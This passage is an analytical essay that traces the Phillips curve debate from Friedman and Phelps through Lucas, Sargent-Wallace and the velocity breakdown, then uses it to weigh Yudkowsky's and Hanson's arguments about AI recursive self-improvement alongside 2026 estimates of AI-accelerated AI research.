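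Evidence from earlier inflations was more mixed. Northcott uses the German hyperinflation of 1923 as a case where fitting a past event is enough to support a theory, because rapid money creation is the only plausible explanation. That is good evidence about what causes inflation, but Friedman's claim was about unemployment. His example there was Brazil, where a government fighting inflation might have raised unemployment in several ways.

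Better evidence was available, but nobody had yet used it. Lucas's *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* compared eighteen countries using no data from after 1967, so an economist could have begun that study in the month of Friedman's address. The tests that economists did run in 1968 went against Friedman and Phelps's prediction, and Sargent did not give his reason for distrusting those tests until three years later.

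### Why adaptive expectations could be replaced

The trade-off between inflation and unemployment is temporary under any rule for forming expectations that eventually lets people forecast steady inflation correctly. Phelps had not committed to one exact formula in 1967, so a careful reader could already see this.

Economists have since changed the formula several times. The table builds on Cochrane's account of the versions. In every version, inflation equals the expected rate when unemployment is at the natural rate.

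| What the equation uses for expected inflation | Low unemployment goes with | Lasting trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | High inflation | Yes |
| Past inflation | Rising inflation | No |
| The best forecast that people could make last year of this year's inflation | Inflation above that forecast | No |
| The best forecast that firms can make now of next year's inflation | Inflation that firms expect to fall | None, or a very small one |

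The last three rows disagree sharply about the short run. Low unemployment means rising inflation in one and falling inflation in another, and the experience of the 1970s and 1980s looks more like the row with past inflation. On the long run they agree almost completely. (The small exception arises because many versions of the last equation multiply next year's inflation by a number slightly below one.)

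Lucas showed in 1972 that Friedman's conclusion could be reached with rational expectations instead of adaptive ones. De Vroey (2010), in *Lucas on the Lucasian Transformation of Macroeconomics*, recounts how Lucas came to reject adaptive expectations, which he had used in a 1969 model of the labour market published with Leonard Rapping. While working on how firms invest, Lucas noticed that if he made firms assume that today's price would last for ever, they missed profits that he could see himself. He concluded that a theory with such profits in it had to be wrong.

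The accelerationist prediction assumed that people extrapolate from past inflation. It failed after 2008, but the long-run claim did not. Readers could have judged which parts of the argument to trust by checking which still held under different assumptions about how people form expectations. This check is limited because all the assumptions under which the long-run claim holds require people to notice inflation eventually. If people ignore low inflation indefinitely, the trade-off between inflation and unemployment lasts.

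### What should have held a reader back

If inflation had held at 7 per cent a year through the 1970s and unemployment had stayed at 3.5 per cent, Friedman's supporters could still have defended his prediction. They could have said that the natural rate had fallen, since Friedman had allowed it to move and nobody could observe it, or that ten years was too soon to judge, since he had said full adjustment would take a couple of decades.

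The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false theory would probably fail it. By that standard the 1970s were a fairly mild test. But Friedman had also said that the effects of unexpected inflation would start to reverse within two to five years, so a whole decade of low unemployment with steady inflation would have counted against the theory, even allowing for the excuses its defenders could have made.

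The long time scale also weakened the practical advice. Cochrane points out that if people take several decades to adjust, a central bank could hold interest rates down for decades too, which is hard to reconcile with Friedman's claim that it could do so only for very limited periods. By the same reasoning, it could hold unemployment down for decades, so a politician in 1968 who accepted the whole address might still have chosen the boom.

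A careful reader in 1968 had good reason to expect that several years of 5 per cent inflation would push the Phillips curve upwards, but no good basis for saying when. Theory made it reasonable to bet that the curve would rise by the full amount of the expected inflation, although estimates put the shift at only about 0.4 of that amount.

### Sargent and Wallace's stronger claim

In 1975 Sargent and Wallace used the same style of reasoning to reach a much bolder conclusion, that predictable monetary policy cannot affect output even for a short time. A stripped-down version of their argument needs two equations:

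$$y_t = y^* + \alpha(\pi_t - \pi^e_t), \qquad \pi_t = m_t + e_t$$

Output is $y$, and $y^*$ is its normal level. The central bank's rule produces inflation of $m$, and $e$ is a surprise that nobody could forecast. If people know the rule and have rational expectations, they expect inflation of exactly $m$. The forecasting error is then just $e$, and

$$y_t = y^* + \alpha e_t$$

A policy rule that everyone anticipates has no effect on unemployment. For example, if the central bank always responds to a recession with enough money to add 3 points to inflation, people expect it, wages and prices rise by an extra 3 per cent straight away, and the recession is no shorter.

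Robert Barro tested the claim in 1977 on annual American data. He estimated an equation that predicted money growth from past money growth, government spending and earlier unemployment. He treated the predicted growth as what people had anticipated and the rest as a surprise. Surprise money growth lowered unemployment for about two years, while anticipated growth had no detectable effect.

This second apparent success for theory did not last. In 1982 Frederic Mishkin repeated the exercise with quarterly data and let money growth affect output over as long as five years, longer than earlier studies had allowed. This time, anticipated money growth affected output at least as much as surprises did. When Mishkin tested the two halves of the theory separately, the data were fairly consistent with rational expectations but strongly contradicted the claim that anticipated policy has no effect.

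Barro found that unexpected money growth still affected unemployment two years later, which is odd if only surprises matter, since by then everybody knows about it. Lucas tried in 1975 to explain such lasting effects within his own theory, but De Vroey quotes him as later calling the paper "a dead end". Cochrane (2023), who admires Lucas's work, says the prediction about unexpected money growth did not hold up.

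The weak premise was that wages and prices can respond at once. Stanley Fischer showed in 1977 that if workers and firms sign two-year contracts, the central bank can respond to events that occur after they sign. Even a response that everyone understands then affects employment until the contracts run out. Phelps and John Taylor reached a similar result that year for firms that set prices in advance. Phelps saw no conflict with his earlier work, since contracts expire and the long-run curve can still be vertical.

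### Friedman's inflation forecasts after 1976

Friedman's warnings about inflation in the late 1970s contradicted nearly everyone else's expectations. Early in 1977, American output was about 9 per cent below its normal level by official figures, and Alice Rivlin, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, said that extra demand would probably not add greatly to inflation. Tobin objected that a column Friedman wrote in October 1977 implied the economy had no slack left. The budget office now estimates that output passed its normal level in about the third quarter of that year. Nelson (2025) reports these exchanges in *Milton Friedman and the Second Wave of the Great Inflation, 1976–1980*.

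Friedman avoided the mistake by ignoring estimates of slack, as his 1967 address had advised. He looked instead at a broad measure of the money stock, which grew by more than 10 per cent a year in 1976 and 1977, and applied his rule that inflation follows money growth by about two years. In mid-1978 he also forecast that inflation would peak at 10 to 13 per cent in the last quarter of 1979. It peaked one quarter later, at over 14 per cent. He had some luck in getting so close, because oil prices and the way the consumer price index counted mortgage costs pushed the index up. But broader price measures also reached double digits.

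A few years later much the same method failed. Money grew very fast again from mid-1982, and in 1983 Friedman warned that inflation would climb steeply over the next two years. Instead it stayed near 4 per cent and then fell. He admitted in 1986 that he had been wrong and had no good explanation. Nelson adds that Friedman substantially revised his account of 1979–83 after 1984.

An accounting identity shows where the forecast went wrong:

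growth of money + growth of velocity = inflation + growth of output

Velocity is the number of times a year that the average dollar is spent on newly produced goods and services. For cash and checking accounts, it had risen by about 3 per cent a year for three decades. If money grows by 10 per cent and output by 4 per cent, that trend implies inflation of 9 per cent. If velocity falls by 3 per cent instead, inflation is 3 per cent. Velocity started to fall in the early 1980s. Interest rates were coming down and banks had begun to pay interest on checking accounts, so people were content to hold more money without spending it.

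Both failed predictions depended on a premise that the 1967 argument didn't need. Sargent and Wallace's required wages to adjust immediately, and Friedman's in 1983 required velocity to keep to its old path. The 1967 argument described where unemployment would end up. Workers who had underestimated inflation had a reason to ask for higher wages, and this pushed unemployment toward that level. A critic could have questioned the extra premises at the time, because three-year wage contracts were common in American industry in 1975 and the new interest-bearing checking accounts were legal nationwide from 1981.

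Both vague and precise predictions can succeed. Friedman's forecasts of 1977 and 1978 gave dates and numbers, depended on velocity being predictable, and were very accurate. They worked because the relation between money and spending held for a few more years, but their success couldn't show how long it would last. Cochrane sees the later breakdown as an example of Friedman's own point about the Phillips curve, because the relation failed once the Federal Reserve began to rely on it for policy.

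## The Phillips curve as a precedent in arguments about advanced AI

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the breakdown of the Phillips curve to argue that past trends in technology will not hold once machines do the research. His subject is the "intelligence explosion", which the British statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a successor better than itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asks how much progress would speed up if AI systems used their improved abilities to advance AI research, and what kind of evidence could answer that question.

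### Moore's law with machines as researchers

Moore's law, in the version Yudkowsky uses, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had a graph that continued this trend past the point where a $1,000 computer matches a human brain, to a computer a billion times as powerful. Yudkowsky asked him whether the trend would stay the same once such minds existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. He also suggested, on the spot, that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as their designers' intelligence.

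Yudkowsky thinks this has the causes backwards. Engineers improve chips, so the pace should depend on how fast the engineers work, and it held steady because human brains did. His argument runs parallel to Friedman and Phelps's:

| Step | Phillips curve | Moore's law |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the data | Lower unemployment goes with faster growth of wages or prices | Transistor counts double every eighteen months |
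| Condition behind the data | People do not expect lasting high inflation | Human researchers think at a constant speed |
| What changes | A government keeps inflation high to lower unemployment | Computers do the research |
| Why the pattern moves | Workers and firms build the expected inflation into wages and prices | Better chips make the researchers faster, so the next chips come sooner |
| Predicted direction | More inflation at each unemployment rate | Doublings in less than eighteen months |
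| Predicted size | One point for each point of expected inflation | None |

On a naive calculation, if the researchers run on the chips they design, the first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months, the next 9, and the next 4.5, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, since physical limits would prevent it, but he does think progress would be much faster than Moore's law. Anyone who expects chips to become harder to improve by just enough to cancel the gain from faster researchers has to explain why that would start when machines take over the research.

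He supports this with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds a million times as fast as ours are physically possible. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and it would be strange if it still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips. This is a good argument against tying progress to the calendar, but it is weaker on how large the speed-up would be, because building a chip factory takes time however fast its designers think.

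Yudkowsky uses Moore's law only as an illustration. He expects better algorithms to matter more than faster thinking, and he had no measured curve for the gains from better algorithms.

### Hanson's objection and the choice of past cases

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson argued with Yudkowsky about these questions. Hanson favours the "outside view", which means forecasting from what happened in similar past cases instead of from the details of the present one. This works well for everyday plans. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year's date than by imagining this year's trips. Hanson's past cases were the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a period of faster growth. He inferred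 that another such change might come within a century or so, after which the economy's doubling time would be a week to a month.

Hanson objects to arguments like the one about Moore's law because new mechanisms and abstractions are very easy to invent. He thinks they should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on them for unfamiliar ones. He applied this standard to the idea of tools that improve themselves. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, led a team that built tools for building better tools. Hanson thought the conditions were close to ideal for runaway improvement, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and had not become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Yudkowsky answered that the feedback in Engelbart's project was too weak. He may be right, but without a way to measure the feedback, one could excuse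 any failure the same way.

Yudkowsky objects to the outside view because everybody picks different past cases. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Yudkowsky sees no way to settle such a disagreement, but he has some idea of how to check rival causal models against evidence. He also thinks Hanson's doubling times are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, which is fair, since four past transitions can't support such precise estimates. But he concedes that his own model makes only "vague qualitative predictions" and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

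The Phillips curve gives each of them some support. A sceptic's complaint that nobody measures the "difficulty" of improving chips would also have applied to Friedman and Phelps, because nobody had good measurements of expected inflation or the natural rate in 1967. However, Friedman and Phelps would have done well on Hanson's test, because lenders and car workers already protected themselves against inflation. Sargent and Wallace's failure shows that people can look for the causes behind a curve and still find the wrong ones.

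Later attempts to compare the two styles of forecasting don't help much. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, argues that early sceptics about AI risk went wrong by trusting precedent and institutional consensus over reasoning from first principles. But correctly predicting that AI would become important is different from correctly predicting how fast it would improve itself. Plain extrapolation has had successes too. The Foundation for American Innovation describes a paper by University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that the length of task AI can complete would soon stop growing exponentially. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that were still on the trend. Those releases can't rule out a later plateau, but on that occasion extending the trend worked better than reasoning about why it would slow.

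### How far the comparison holds

Yudkowsky draws his lesson from the Lucas critique and doesn't mention Friedman or Phelps in his account of it. He needs a precedent showing that people can foresee such a breakdown by reasoning, and the critique can't show this because Lucas published it in 1976, after the curve had broken down. The critique also doesn't specify the direction of the change. Friedman and Phelps's argument of 1967 and 1968 is a better precedent because they identified the condition that was about to change and predicted which way the curve would move. Yudkowsky also identifies a condition that is about to change and predicts the direction of the resulting change.

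Friedman and Phelps also had a measured curve to argue about. Yudkowsky had one too, Moore's law, which was much more regular than the American Phillips curve that Samuelson and Solow had partly guessed.

His principle, that faster researchers finish sooner, is less secure than Friedman and Phelps's principle that people care about what their money buys. Faster researchers obviously finish sooner when a single task takes only thought, but a whole field also needs experiments and equipment, and it may run short of easy discoveries. Friedman and Phelps's principle also implied a number, a coefficient of one on expected inflation. No general fact about research implies a number for how much a better AI system speeds up the search for the next one.

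That number matters a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition can be written as

$$a + bc > 1$$

Here $a$ is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly raises the amount of further improvement each year. The same improvement makes AI systems $c$ per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises research output by $b$ per cent. Suppose $a$ is 0.4, because ideas get harder to find. If $bc$ is also 0.4, the total $a + bc$ is 0.8 and growth slows, but if $bc$ is 0.8, the total is 1.2 and growth keeps speeding up. The accelerationist prediction about inflation likewise depended on whether a coefficient reached one.

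Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent, and that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They think this figure has been rising. Estimates of the coefficient on expected inflation also rose over time, so the 9 per cent figure does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration. But in 1968 there was a theoretical reason to expect that coefficient to be one, and there is no similar reason to expect the productivity gain to reach 15 per cent.

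Friedman and Phelps also had the advantage of an early test, because inflation rose and stayed high within a few years of their articles. Yudkowsky's argument applies only when machines do much of the research, and for more than a decade after the 2008 debate they did not. During that time, neither steady progress in chips or AI nor impressive new AI systems were evidence for or against his argument.

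### The Lucas critique in AI evaluation and simulation

Recent writers on AI have also applied the critique to problems other than self-improvement. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe it as related to the gaming of benchmarks. Benchmark gaming is closer to Lucas's original point than Moore's law is, because it involves people responding to a rule. Developers learn which tests win them customers and funding and train their models accordingly, so a score that once tracked usefulness stops doing so. In their simulation, keeping test questions private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They offer this as a hypothesis to investigate, not as a forecast.

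*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) uses the critique to predict that AI models which learn how an economy behaves from past data will fail when the policy rule changes. Its experiments showed this failure. An economic model that keeps preferences and technology separate from policy can instead be solved again under the new rule. This advantage depends on the economic model being right, though, and Estrella and Fuhrer's results for real economies are a reason for caution.

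*General Social Agents* (2025) is more optimistic about language models that stand in for people in simulated experiments. Older simulations follow fixed rules, but a language model can read about a new policy and reason about how to respond, so the critique may apply less to it, or not at all. This is plausible, but the model learned from text about how people behaved under earlier policies. The paper recommends checking the simulated people against real behaviour in several related settings.

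### Whether AI research has sped up AI progress

AI systems now do enough AI research for a first test of Yudkowsky's argument. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, though none can yet design its successor without people. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed. It cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress in the next few years would fit six years of advances into two. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20 per cent, and skilled general forecasters put it at 8 per cent.

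The most direct evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, had staff at the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous nineteen months (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was before.

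The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the public index, also warns that more frequent releases can by themselves look like faster progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

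*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) had raised the possibility that more automation would only keep progress at its existing pace. Kurzweil had told Yudkowsky something similar. METR's result is evidence against that possibility, at least for one company over one year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work must speed up much more than overall progress does. Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling it requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the figure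 today at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

Predictions of this relation varied widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was then seeing, or about a fortyfold gain. The article's own guess was fivefold. The timing surprised forecasters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed-up several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

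METR's finding matches Yudkowsky's claim about the direction, but it doesn't support the naive calculation that researchers who work ten times as fast make progress ten times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would make progress about twice as fast. METR's finding also doesn't test the claim about Moore's law, because METR measured AI models, not chips.

Yudkowsky also made the more specific prediction that a self-improving system would either stall without outside help or start improving very rapidly, with little in between. Nobody can check that while people and AI systems still do the research together. The view he attributes to Hanson, that AI raises the rate of growth gradually, fits a doubling over one year just as well. The two views differ on what happens when a company stops adding staff and computing power. If Yudkowsky is right, progress could keep accelerating.
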